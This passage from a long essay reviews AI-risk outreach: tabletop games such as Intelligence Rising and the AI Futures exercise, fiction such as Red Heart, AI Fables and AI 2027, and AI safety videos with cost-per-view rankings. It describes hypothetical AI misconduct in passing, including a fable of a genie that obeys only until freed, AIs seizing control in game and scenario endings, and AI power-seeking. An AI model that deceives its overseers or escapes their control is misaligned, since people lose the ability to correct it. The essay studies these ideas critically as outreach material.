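Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that many players changed their beliefs. They write that big changes are possible, which they had not expected when they started. They also write that the game made it normal to discuss drastic change from AI in workplaces where the subject might otherwise seem too speculative. Players came to see how other people's plans can defeat good intentions, and how much depends on computer security.

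They have also noticed that players worry about privacy, disinformation and bias in the first rounds and about catastrophe later. This shift would happen even if nobody changed their mind, because the technology tree contains more dangerous AI in later rounds and players have to deal with it. A player may talk about extinction for an hour and still think it very unlikely outside the game.

The designers say that all this is their own impression from talking to players during and just after the games. Facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and prepared a client's report for about a quarter of them, so the evidence from many games is mainly memory. Some clients paid the designers to run the game, which is another reason to want an independent check.

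The players weren't representative of the public either. In at least 25 of the games, most participants worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to do so. The five largest games, with 20 to 60 people each, took place at effective altruism conferences. Universities, student groups, think tanks and training courses account for most of the rest, and four games took place at AI companies. If the usual group sizes held, between 400 and 750 people took part. Governments aren't listed as a category, although three games are listed under "other". In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (March 2025), Gruetzemacher said he would like to run the game in Washington, especially for members of the Trump administration.

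A separate evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues was meant to provide firmer evidence through surveys and interviews. Mani had helped to design the online version. The 2025 journal version of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' paper still described the evaluation as forthcoming. CSER says that facilitators survey players before and after the exercise and observe them during it.

A before-and-after survey works better for a game than for a play. The hypothetical theatre's two surveys were far enough apart for the news to change people's views. Little news breaks during a four-hour game, so any shift in the players' answers probably comes from the session. Some of the shift could still be a demand effect, with players giving the answers they think the facilitator wants, since they have just spent hours with someone who cares about the subject. The shift could also fade within weeks.

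University courses, which account for seven of the games, could provide a fairer test. Lecturers could randomly assign half of a class to play one week and the other half to play the next, and survey everyone in between. The test would need quite a few classes, because people who play in the same game influence one another and their answers aren't independent evidence.

### Games for other players

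The *AGI development role-playing game* is a home-made game for community members, based on *Intelligence Rising* and created by someone who had played with EA groups in Delft and elsewhere. It has five rounds, each representing three years, and winning is optional. One of the roles is the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to prevent misalignment. In each round, the groups negotiate for twenty minutes and may tell the organisers about one secret action, then spend ten minutes presenting up to two public actions. The instructions recommend the game for people who already have a basic understanding of the risks, so it is better suited to deepening members' interest than to reaching outsiders.

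The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which one person plays the AI. Steven Adler describes taking this part in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in June 2025. Each half-hour round represents a few months, and his character becomes more capable as the game goes on, including at training still more powerful systems. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably make better plans. If so, the exercise may make the humans' task look easier than it would be. Adler says in his title that the exercise changed his thinking, but he was already writing about AI safety, and one person's account doesn't show how often the exercise has that effect.

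The exercise can last six hours or more, which limits who will play it. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten *Intelligence Rising* and that "it just doesn't work", although an abridged version takes about three hours. One person who had played both the AI Futures exercise and a separate ninety-minute wargame thought the wargame had perhaps taught them about as much. A survey could compare the two lengths quite cheaply, and the answer matters because a facilitator who needed ninety minutes instead of six hours could reach four times as many groups.

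RAND, an American policy research organisation, has designed exercises that are closer to the work of government. In its *Day After AGI* series, participants play members of a committee of the US National Security Council. They face an acute crisis that also marks a step towards much more powerful AI, hear options from their staff and have to agree on a response to recommend to the president. Teams in *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, compete with one another. An official might find the committee more realistic, but would learn less about how a rival's fear can make a treaty fail.

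The best data from players come from a game that has little to do with extinction. On 3 December 2024, thirty students, teachers and other staff in Amsterdam played *Age of Intelligence*. It is a megagame, a role-play for dozens of people in many teams. Nations tried to keep their citizens' trust, companies tried to sell AI, journalists reported on both, and an activist pressed for ethical behaviour. A nation with an ageing population might buy a system that monitors patients at home. The company would then have to explain to a referee how it would protect the patients' data, and a dice roll would settle how well the plan worked.

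In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha, Bouwer and colleagues report that 28 of the 30 participants filled in a questionnaire. Respondents had most enjoyed negotiating and working with others. Many had struggled with the rules, and some had felt overwhelmed. One player described having to think about how a decision would affect millions of people. At least three respondents had been referees, whose experience differed from that of ordinary players.

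Palha and colleagues assessed what people had learned about AI and ethics by asking them after the game how much they thought they had learned. People who have just enjoyed a game may overstate how much they learned from it. A short quiz on the same ethical principles before and after the game would have shown whether they knew any more.

The team also interviewed eleven players and was still analysing the results when it wrote Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Evaluation MEGA project*, but the university's *Age of Intelligence* includes a few early remarks. The word "chaos" came up, often as praise, and one interviewee suggested that morals easily slide when there are material goals to reach. The American player in the nuclear game had discovered the same thing about himself. Two people in very different games are not much evidence, but games may convey this better than lectures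 do, because players catch themselves letting their morals slide.

Palha and colleagues cite a similar megagame on climate change at Linköping University in Sweden in 2020. Players had to share limited resources among competing needs, and the Linköping researchers found that the game raised awareness of how to limit climate change and adapt to it. Palha and colleagues don't give figures for how large the effect was or how long it lasted. Climate change is easier to turn into a game with realistic consequences, because scientists know much more about how the climate responds to emissions than about how a superintelligence would behave.

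### The rules carry assumptions

Designers of a game about the AI race have to decide how fast AI improves, who has power and what counts as winning. Both they and the players may mistake those decisions for facts about the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want policymakers to take one lesson from their game in particular, among others, that governments fall behind and react too late. But they also say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. If governments fall behind in most games, that shows that the rules work as intended, and perhaps that players are slow to respond to them, but it can't show that real governments will be late.

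The observation that China nationalises its companies more easily than the US does, and benefits from it, also reflects the game's design. The facilitator makes the American team overcome opposition in Congress or a legal challenge before it can nationalise a company. This rule is based on the designers' own guess about American politics, though the guess is reasonable.

The rules for winning also affect how people play. In the nuclear game, the American player wanted the treaty to last, but keeping it might have let China win immediately on points. He later asked for a version that everyone could win together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is in practice another's loss. One would expect players to cheat and launch sudden attacks under such rules, whatever real governments would do.

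The players of China and Tencent often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, though nobody had told them to. Players also resisted some of the designers' ideas, and many objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to take control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that these players may have been realistic about markets, but also suspect that they had trouble imagining something so unfamiliar.

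The designers' fullest answer to the objection concerns the speed of AI progress. In 2020 Avin and colleagues acknowledged that their game assumed fairly rapid progress, which experts disagreed about. They gave three reasons for this assumption: role-play is most useful for exploring large and uncertain changes, a fast game is more engaging, and decision-makers need to prepare if such changes could come within decades. They said they pointed out this bias in every debrief.

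In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues added that they had deliberately made progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that AI might advance faster than they expected. Real progress turned out closer to the game than to those estimates. This is a good reply on speed, since a player who left a game in 2020 expecting faster progress was better informed than before. It doesn't support the rules about governments, China or winning, which nobody has been able to check in the same way. A few minutes of caveats in a debrief may also do little to offset four hours of vivid experience.

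A designer can also have a conclusion in mind before the game starts. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he hoped to help the Trump administration realise that some coordination on AI development is necessary. If officials agreed with him after playing, that would not be independent support for his view, though he may well be right, and teaching people something you believe is a normal aim for outreach.

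Players would see how much a game's outcome depends on an assumption if they changed it and played again. One participant in the AI Futures exercise has played two versions. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI, it led an agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried power, the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. An organiser could run both versions for the same group over a weekend and let the players debate which assumptions were more realistic.

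## What has written fiction about AI risk tried to do?

People worried about AI have written novels, fables and a forecast in narrative form, hoping to reach far more people than tabletop exercises can, since those need a facilitator and a free afternoon. The best-known story to come out of the field has almost nothing to do with AI.

### A wizard who runs experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free online, in instalments, between 2010 and 2015. Harry grows up with a scientist for an adoptive father and arrives at Hogwarts determined to run experiments on magic. Yudkowsky uses the plot to teach habits of thought. In an early chapter, Harry tells Hermione that 2, 4 and 6 fit a secret rule and asks her to work it out by suggesting other sets of three. She suggests only sets that fit her first guess, hears "yes" every time and gives the wrong answer.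 The rule is just that each number is bigger than the last. Readers who make the same mistake learn to look for evidence against their own ideas.

The book doesn't teach readers what misalignment is. Even so, several AI researchers reportedly became involved in reducing existential risk largely because of it. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, mentions Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász in his 2025 essay *Red Heart is Now Available*. Readers probably liked the book's way of thinking, looked up what else Yudkowsky had written, and found his arguments about AI. If so, another novelist couldn't easily repeat his success without a similar body of essays for readers to find.

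### Max Harms's novels

The narrator of Harms's *Crystal Society*, the first book of a trilogy he finished in 2018, is one of several artificial minds that share a robot's body. When he began writing about AI, talking to a computer in ordinary language was still science fiction. Millions of people now do it, but Harms complains that almost no novelist writes about the technology as it is, and that most fictional AIs are still weird humans. He would like somebody to write a hugely popular, entertaining novel that teaches people about real AI.

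*Red Heart* (2025) is Harms's own attempt at that novel, though he says it probably isn't the one. It is a spy thriller about a Chinese AI project, set in a world almost identical to the real one of 2025. Several characters are Chinese communists of different kinds, because Harms also hopes that readers who understand people in rival countries will be less willing to race them. He thinks the story comes first, and the blogger Bayesian Investor, in a 2025 review also titled *Red Heart*, agrees that he mostly puts a good plot ahead of serious analysis.

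The novel's main technical idea is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The reviewer Bayesian Investor found the novel a decent picture of how corrigibility would work if engineers got it right, but no substitute for technical writing. The novel also raises the political question of whose correction an AI should accept. Harms implies that people may have to give up on letting large numbers of citizens influence the leading AI, which the reviewer thought the novel did little to justify. A novelist can make the plot turn out that way without arguing for the claim, as an essayist would have to.

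Few people seem to have read *Red Heart* so far. When a fan wrote *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, the novel had one review on the book site Goodreads, and *Crystal Society*, after years on sale, had 81. Most readers never post a review, so the readership is larger than these counts, but it is tiny beside that of a bestseller. Very few of the literary agents Harms approached were interested. One warned that a white author writing about China would probably need a Chinese co-author, and that the book might not reach shops until 2027. Harms thought 2027 was far too late and published it himself.

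### Three genies and a sausage

In 2023 a writer with the username Bard proposed a much shorter form. *AI Fables* asks for stories that people could read around a fire on a winter's night, each with one small lesson about AI. Bard wanted to give readers the pieces of the argument, for example that an AI might not think like a person at all, and let them reach their own conclusions. Bard disliked propaganda and didn't want stories with a message such as "AI safety research is good".

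A scene from the serial novel *Soul Bound* is a good example of how fiction can explain misalignment. Wellington, who works with powerful software, introduces a singer called Kafana to three genies. They show her the results of her wishes in pictures, so nobody gets hurt. She asks Tom, who is weak, for a tasty sausage, and he puts one on a plate. She asks Dick, who is stronger, for the same thing, and the sausage appears through her head. She tries more careful wording, but falling sausages crush whole cities, and poisoned ones kill everybody on Earth. She finally succeeds by telling Dick to read her mind and provide sausages in the way that would please her most if she understood all the consequences.

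Harry, the last genie, is stronger still and sincerely wants to help, but he grants only one wish, and nobody can stop him once he starts. Kafana asks for the most human happiness possible and sees people crowded into cages, kept blissful by drug feeds. She asks for meaningful lives full of fun and sees humanity wipe out alien species to make room for more orchestras. Then Wellington tells Tom, who is weak, to make himself as powerful as Harry, and Tom starts to grow. Wellington explains that the software he has already given Kafana could do the same.

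The scene illustrates three points that would fit in a textbook paragraph: a system can follow an instruction yet defeat its purpose, mistakes get worse as the system gets stronger, and a weak system may not stay weak. The reader also joins Kafana in trying to beat Dick, thinks of a better wording, and sees it fail too. This is what Bard means by conveying an intuition as well as an idea.

The genie scene may give readers the wrong intuition. One commenter on *AI Fables*, who had written genie stories before, now considers them a trap for writers. Kafana has to choose the right wish, but engineers who train an AI with rewards can't make a wish at all, because nobody knows how to give such a system particular goals or keep them the same as it becomes smarter. Another commenter answered that engineers may yet learn to give an AI particular goals, and would then need to choose them well. That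 is true, but someone who knew only the genie scene would think the solution is better wording, and would not realize that engineers first have to learn how to give an AI the goals they choose.

Bard had noticed this gap and asked for a fable about it. In such a story, an apprentice genie might grant every wish perfectly for years because that is how apprentices earn their freedom. On the day he is freed, his master discovers that he never cared about the wishes.

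Damon Sasi, a writer who had helped develop the idea, then ran a contest with prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for stories of up to about 6,000 words (*Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!*). *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports between 33 and 40 entries, depending on how one counts, and about 21 more stories and scripts from people at a related writing retreat. Richard Ngo won with *The King and the Golem*, about how hard it is to justify trust in a person or a tool, and what is lost by trusting nothing. Alexander Wales came second with a story in which people defer to a machine that decides better than they do, until its small mistakes add up to a disaster.

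The prize money came to less than $100 per entry, which is very cheap, though the writers gave their time for free. Finding readers was harder. A former winner of two similar contests commented under the announcement that even winning stories don't usually circulate much. Another commenter guessed that a few hundred people would watch a video he tweeted about, but fewer than ten would read a story he recommended. The organisers planned an anthology and hoped to turn some of the stories into animations.

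### A forecast told as a story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes period by period how AI might speed up its own development while the US and China compete. It has two endings, one in which the companies race on and lose control of their AI and one in which they slow down. Its main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2027* points to a forecast he wrote in 2021, which anticipated US limits on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

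Kokotajlo says *AI 2027* is not fiction in the usual sense. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that most authors write to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team wrote down its best guess. More than 100 people commented on the draft. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, without changing what happens. Kokotajlo estimates that the work took five people more than half a year full-time, and later in the interview says five people for a year. That is between two and a half and five person-years, far more than most novelists can put into a book.

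Kokotajlo also recommends writing scenarios for what the writer learns. While preparing *AI 2027*, his team played war games about the later stages, and in one of them somebody suggested that very capable AIs could design a reliable lie detector. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then. In the game, the detector let the US and China make a treaty that both trusted, because each could ask the other's leaders every day whether anyone was cheating. The president also used it to test his own people for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

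### Why its advocates expect fiction to work

Harms gives the fullest case for fiction. One of his reasons is that people will read 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend but hardly ever 300 pages of dry non-fiction. He has met many laypeople who finished *AI 2027* but would never have read a technical paper half as long. He also thinks readers argue less with a character than with an essayist. If a character in a novel is a communist, for example, readers don't need to refute him. He adds that good jokes spread further than good statistics.

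Another reason to write fiction about AI risk is that an author can set disputes aside. People disagree about whether present AI systems really seek power or only imitate characters who do, but a novelist can decide that one system does seek power and explore what follows. This makes an abstract danger concrete, and it is useful for the same reason that thought experiments are useful in physics.

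Harms's remaining reason depends on readers making a mistake. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that covers the same events. For example, they may think an AI is more likely to black out Chicago after an engineer ignores a warning than to cause a blackout anywhere, even though the first event is one case of the second. Each added detail makes a story feel more real, but it also makes the story less likely to come true. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of happening.

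Harms knows that this helps liars as much as honest writers, and he thinks the same is true of all his reasons, except possibly lower defensiveness. Even that seems to help both, since a less defensive reader will also accept false ideas more easily. So his reasons, if they are right, support the view that fiction is persuasive, but not that it leaves people better informed.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

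Harms's main example is Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames*, a film in which a teenage hacker gets into a military supercomputer whose AI almost starts a third world war. Reagan watched it in the summer of 1983 and, newly worried about hackers, ordered a national security review. According to Harms, the answer was that the problem was "much worse than you think". The Department of Defense soon revised its computer security policies, and the government introduced its first directives and laws against malicious hacking.

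If events went as Harms describes, a film prompted a president to ask a question he hadn't asked before, which is impressive. Whether the film caused the laws is much less clear. The officials who told Reagan that the problem was worse than he thought either already knew about it or discovered it without much trouble, so the warning might have reached him anyway, perhaps after a real break-in. Congress also had to pass the laws, and most of its members hadn't been at the screening. The film may have brought the policy forward by a few years or a few months, and we can't tell which from Harms's short account.

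Reagan didn't take up the film's warning about AI, either. The machine in *WarGames* nearly destroys the world, but the review and the laws were about people who break into computers. He seems to have responded to the part of the plot his officials could confirm and address.

One case also can't show how often films change policy. Harms picked this one because it worked, and he would also need to count the films that presidents watched without changing policy. His essay includes a possible example. Reagan loved *The Day the Earth Stood Still* and repeatedly told Colin Powell and Mikhail Gorbachev that an alien invasion would bring the United States and the Soviet Union together, but Harms mentions no policy that resulted. He also suggests that an old spy film starring Reagan may have inspired the president's missile defence programme, though he admits this could be a coincidence.

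If Reagan saw 300 films in office and one of them led to a security review, the rate would be one in 300, counting only films that reached the president. A novelist with a few hundred readers has much worse odds. The attempt could still be worthwhile if one success were valuable enough, but that depends on how much time and money it takes.

An author can't control what an influential reader does with a story, either. Harms also cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel about a catastrophic atomic war. Szilard took it as mere fiction at the time, but he remembered it in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harvesting nuclear power. Szilard set out to prove Rutherford wrong. Nine years later he was involved in the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, and so helped to make the atomic bomb possible.

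### A story is not data

One objection to learning about the future from fiction is that the author decides what happens. A novel in which AI kills everybody is no more evidence about AI than one in which it cures cancer. Seeing murderous robots in many films shows what screenwriters like to write. Kokotajlo, who has spent years working on scenarios, told Sun that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly.

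Harms recalls confidently telling an important stranger at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel some years earlier and forgotten the source. Many people similarly believe that a silencer makes a gun almost silent, because they have only heard one in films. Readers are most likely to pick up false beliefs this way when they have no experience to check a story against, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

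The advocates' best reply is that fiction can explain a possibility without proving that it is likely. Many people dismiss the danger because they can't imagine how software could hurt anyone, and a single believable story can show them how, even if its events are improbable. To judge how likely the danger is, readers would have to look at other evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests.

This reply is logically correct, but it relies on readers to separate what is possible from what is likely. If Harms is right that vivid detail makes events feel likely, many readers will come away thinking that the events are likely, whatever the author intended. He advises writers to point out what they are unsure of, and to let readers think about it before the plot resolves it. Kokotajlo would prefer to have many scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possible futures. He says that the chance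 of events going exactly as in *AI 2027* is extremely small. But when his team held a contest for other people's scenarios, it received only about 15, mostly of low quality, and his own remained the one that people discussed.

People can check *AI 2027* against its dates, which is an advantage over a novel. The research behind it is also a kind of evidence, though turning it into a story adds none. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, calls it a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he reports that one of the scenario's creators had moved the expected date back, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. The later date doesn't refute the scenario, since Kokotajlo had always described it as uncertain and 2027 hasn't begun. But Krishnan's anger suggests that at least one official mistook a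 best guess for a firm prediction.

### What readers say

Several people have told Harms that *Crystal Society* made them aware of the risks of AI and changed their lives. One reader wrote to him that the trilogy was a major reason for becoming concerned. It had explained the difference between a mind that is merely faster than a human one and a mind that is qualitatively better, and led the reader to Nick Bostrom's work. These accounts are believable, especially given the detail about Bostrom, but people whom the trilogy did not move had little reason to write to its author, and those who did write might have found Bostrom some other way. Harms expects that for every person who chose a career because of a story, several chose theirs for other reasons.

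Vice President JD Vance is probably the most powerful known reader of AI fiction, if *AI 2027* counts as fiction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he read it, and he said so in a May 2025 podcast interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

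People who follow the subject disagree about his answer. A critic quoted at length in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that readers mostly take the scenario as a warning about competition with China, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety campaigner would want. Others reply that Washington was preoccupied with China long before *AI 2027*, and that a vice president who doesn't reject a pause outright is already a success. Nobody can tell who is right without knowing what Vance would have said a month before he read the scenario, because he may have learned something about misalignment from it, or it may have confirmed what he already believed about China.

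Kokotajlo's group was more explicit in a new essay, published in July 2026, which recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, the group proposes doing this by slowing research, requiring AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

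## Do films and online videos change viewers' minds, or only reach them?

Video reaches far more people than most plays or novels about AI risk. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about television writers who need a superintelligence as their villain, had 507,000 YouTube views by autumn 2025, more than a thousand times the audience at the Berlin musical's preview. Creators can also see how long people watched. People who fund AI safety videos have therefore argued at length about how to measure viewers' attention, but they have collected very little evidence on whether the videos change what viewers believe.

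### Films, cartoons and a documentary

Suzy Shepherd wrote *Writing Doom*, and the Future of Life Institute gave it the $20,000 grand prize in a contest. The three most popular videos on the institute's own channel are about nuclear war and "slaughterbots", small armed drones that choose their own targets. These videos account for about 12 million of the channel's 17 million views. A drone that kills the people its owner wanted dead is working as intended, so viewers may come away frightened of AI, with good reason, and still know nothing about misalignment.

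The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a video about *AI 2027* that uses a board game to make the scenario easier to picture. It cost about $126,000, including $75,200 of staff time (Chen and Abramovitch, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, 2025). A commenter's later figure of 36 views per dollar implies about 4.5 million views. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned that the next video would probably do worse, because a first hit is partly luck. She also said the team was still finding out whether it could make good videos and wasn't yet focusing on a particular audience.

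Rational Animations, which makes cartoons about AI safety, had more views than any other channel Chen and Abramovitch examined, and had spent about $4.4 million.

In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks AI researchers, company heads and critics what sort of world his child will live in. Focus Features opened it in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It took $1,271,825 over two weeks, with the second week down 62% on the first, according to The Numbers' page *The AI Doc*. If a ticket cost $12, about 106,000 people saw it, or fewer than ten a day in each cinema. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

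Tristan Harris, who appears in the film, hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. Techdirt's reviewer quoted him with horror in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, and thought the film absorbed the panic about AI instead of investigating it. But 86% of the 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive.

By September the film was on Netflix. Harris's nonprofit announced in Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently, but that figure reflects subscriptions, not how many people watched. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for people who have finished the film, offers a discussion guide and an invitation to join a campaign called the Human Movement. The number of people who joined through that page would be better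 evidence of the film's effect than the number of Netflix subscribers. Nobody seems to have published a survey of the film's viewers.

### Putting a price on attention

Austin Chen works at Manifund, the funding website that the three musicals used, and Marcus Abramovitch gives out some of its grants. They wanted a single scale on which a donor could compare video projects, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. The scale they proposed in September 2025 is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which they then divide by cost:

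quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The product of the first three terms is the time people spent watching. Where creators supplied their own figures, Abramovitch used them. Otherwise he assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video. The other three terms are weights:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
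- **Fidelity** measures how well a video conveys an important message. The yardstick is an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If a donor would swap four minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is a quarter.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who most wants viewers to change career, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give that call 0.5.

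To estimate costs, Abramovitch counted unpaid work at the creator's market rate and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors. Counting unpaid work is sensible, because free labour made the musicals look much cheaper than they were.

Abramovitch chose the weights himself after watching the videos for a couple of weeks. He also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they followed. He met most of them at a venue and a social evening in San Francisco. They all mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him, so Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4. No other channel scored above 0.5 for fidelity, so before weighting for alignment, one minute of Miles's videos counts for at least six minutes of Rational Animations.

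Asking people at Mox is a reasonable way to find out who inspires future AI safety researchers in San Francisco, but a poor way to find out who could reach a nurse in Ohio. Abramovitch also suggests income as a rough guide to an audience's value, which would make the average American worth about seven average people. That might suit someone recruiting researchers, but a group that wants voters to worry would need other weights, because a rich person's vote counts the same as anyone else's.

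### The rankings

With the weights applied, Drew Spartz's channel *AI Species* and the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* had two of the best results per dollar. Both earn money, and the podcast's income covers about two-thirds of its estimated costs. Well-made videos of five to thirty minutes also did well, but long podcasts and very short clips did badly.

Rational Animations came eighth. Abramovitch attributes this to its spending, which exceeded that of all the other channels combined, because his ranking divides by dollars spent. The channel also came eighth without the weights, so they don't explain its rank. However, the ranking uses average costs over the channel's whole life, and a donor deciding whether to fund its next cartoon needs to know what that cartoon would cost and how many people would watch it.

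Michael Dickens commented on the post's forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and recalculated the rankings using views instead of minutes. The table shows some of his results beside the cost estimates.

| Channel | Estimated cost | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | $126,000 | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
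| Future of Life Institute | $500,000 | 35 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | $250,000 after income | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

If every view counts the same regardless of length, short clips move from near the bottom of the ranking to the top by a wide margin. Rational Animations does badly by either measure.

Several of the numbers are unreliable. The Future of Life Institute's $500,000 seems to be a guess at the cost of its podcast, but the views are for its whole channel, including Slaughterbots. Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety and posts clips from other people's interviews, pointed this out. He also showed that Abramovitch had estimated the watch time of Trazzi's TikToks at about a tenth of the true figure. They disagreed about the cost too, with Trazzi wanting to count the $8,000 he had earned from a grant and Abramovitch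 wanting to include the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid.

Abramovitch's three weights for the TikToks multiply to 0.1, while Trazzi's multiply to 1. Trazzi's originally multiplied to 2, but he halved his fidelity score after another commenter objected that most people on TikTok are idly scrolling. Miles calculated that the result for his own channel should be 12 to 15 times higher, partly because the count had left out his popular videos for another channel, *Computerphile*.

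A donor can't use a result to choose between two similar channels if it can change tenfold when a creator checks his records. The result can still show very large differences, and Abramovitch claims little more than that. He says the post shouldn't cause large shifts in funding, and he invites people to enter their own weights in his spreadsheet.

Chen and Abramovitch also compare video with other ways of buying attention. Good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8. This comparison favors the channels because their figures include audience weights of at least 2, and the other two figures are unweighted. When Mox proposed a fellowship for video makers, it used a figure of about 120 unweighted minutes per dollar, which is still at least twelve times better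 than paying people to watch. But both estimates for channels cover only those that had survived long enough to be listed, and one commenter noted that a fair average would include the channels that failed.

### *Writing Doom* by the same method

Another commenter asked how *Writing Doom* would score. The 27-minute film has 507,000 views, and viewers watched a third of it on average, which makes 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. Divided by the $20,000 prize, that is 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, nearly twice Mox's average.

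But the $20,000 is a prize Shepherd received after finishing the film, not the cost of making it. Trazzi thinks she spent less than that in cash, but that the total would be larger if it included her time. If the true cost was $40,000, the result falls to 114, and if it was $10,000, the result rises to 456. The Future of Life Institute could reasonably use the $20,000 figure to work out what its own money bought, but it would have to add any other prizes and the cost of running the contest. The unpaid work of other entrants who made films was also part of what it took to find a winner.

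The estimate depends as much on the assumption that the average viewer watched a third of *Writing Doom* as on the film's cost. Trazzi reports that viewers watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. If the average viewer of *Writing Doom* watched 20%, the total viewing time would fall to about 2.7 million minutes.

*The AI Doc* would do surprisingly well on this scale. About 106,000 people watched all 104 minutes in cinemas, which makes about 11 million viewer-minutes. That is more than twice the total for *Writing Doom*, from about a fifth of the audience. The cinemagoers had paid to see the film, so they were probably more interested in AI than people who clicked on a free video, and may have had less to learn.

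The commenter who calculated the figure of 228 guessed that short films like *Writing Doom* change more minds per minute than ordinary explainer videos do. This is plausible, but no survey data exist to test it.

### Does a minute watched change anything?

Critics objected to how the measure counts minutes watched. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Another commenter preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching for an hour, even though the hour adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but said he would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He asked his critics when they had ever acted on a video that lasted a minute or less.

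Spartz cited advertising prices as evidence. Advertisers care about influence, at least over what people buy, and a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video. Length may explain much of that gap. Watching a third of a twenty-minute video takes about thirteen times as long as watching a thirty-second clip, so at the low end of Spartz's range the price per minute is about the same. This modestly supports Abramovitch's decision to treat minutes of short and long videos alike, if persuading people about extinction works anything like selling them products.

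A different complaint is that minutes watched have no value in themselves. One commenter compared counting them to counting the bednets a malaria charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Trials have measured how bednets affect deaths, but nobody has run a trial measuring how minutes of AI safety video affect anything a donor wants.

Abramovitch agreed with much of this. He wrote that funders are paying to get people to think, change careers, protest or write to the government. He defended minutes watched as a proxy for engagement, though an imperfect one. He had started with YouTube because its figures were easy to get.

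Attention can be a very poor proxy for what viewers go on to do. *Siliconversations*, a small animation channel at the time, made a video with ControlAI about how quickly people can email their political representatives. It got about 80,000 views and led to at least 2,000 emails, a rate of 2.5%. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got about 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to what Trazzi heard from people involved. A ranking by attention would almost certainly still put the Rational Animations video ahead. Trazzi thinks the smaller video led to more emails because that was its whole purpose, and its maker pushed viewers relentlessly to write.

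The emails are better evidence than most, because hardly any of those 2,000 people would have written that day without the video. But they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Viewers who were already worried were the most likely to write, and the video appealed to viewers by saying that writing took only 17 seconds.

Finding out whether a film changes viewers' beliefs requires surveying them. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that people's concern about extinction rose by 0.7 points on a ten-point scale after they watched a Fox News video. Like the survey in the theatre foyer, the study had no comparison group, and its result for a news report may not apply to a drama. The producers of *Writing Doom* or *The AI Doc* could still learn something by surveying their own viewers in the same way, and could learn more by randomly assigning half of the respondents to watch something else.

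### Borrowed audiences

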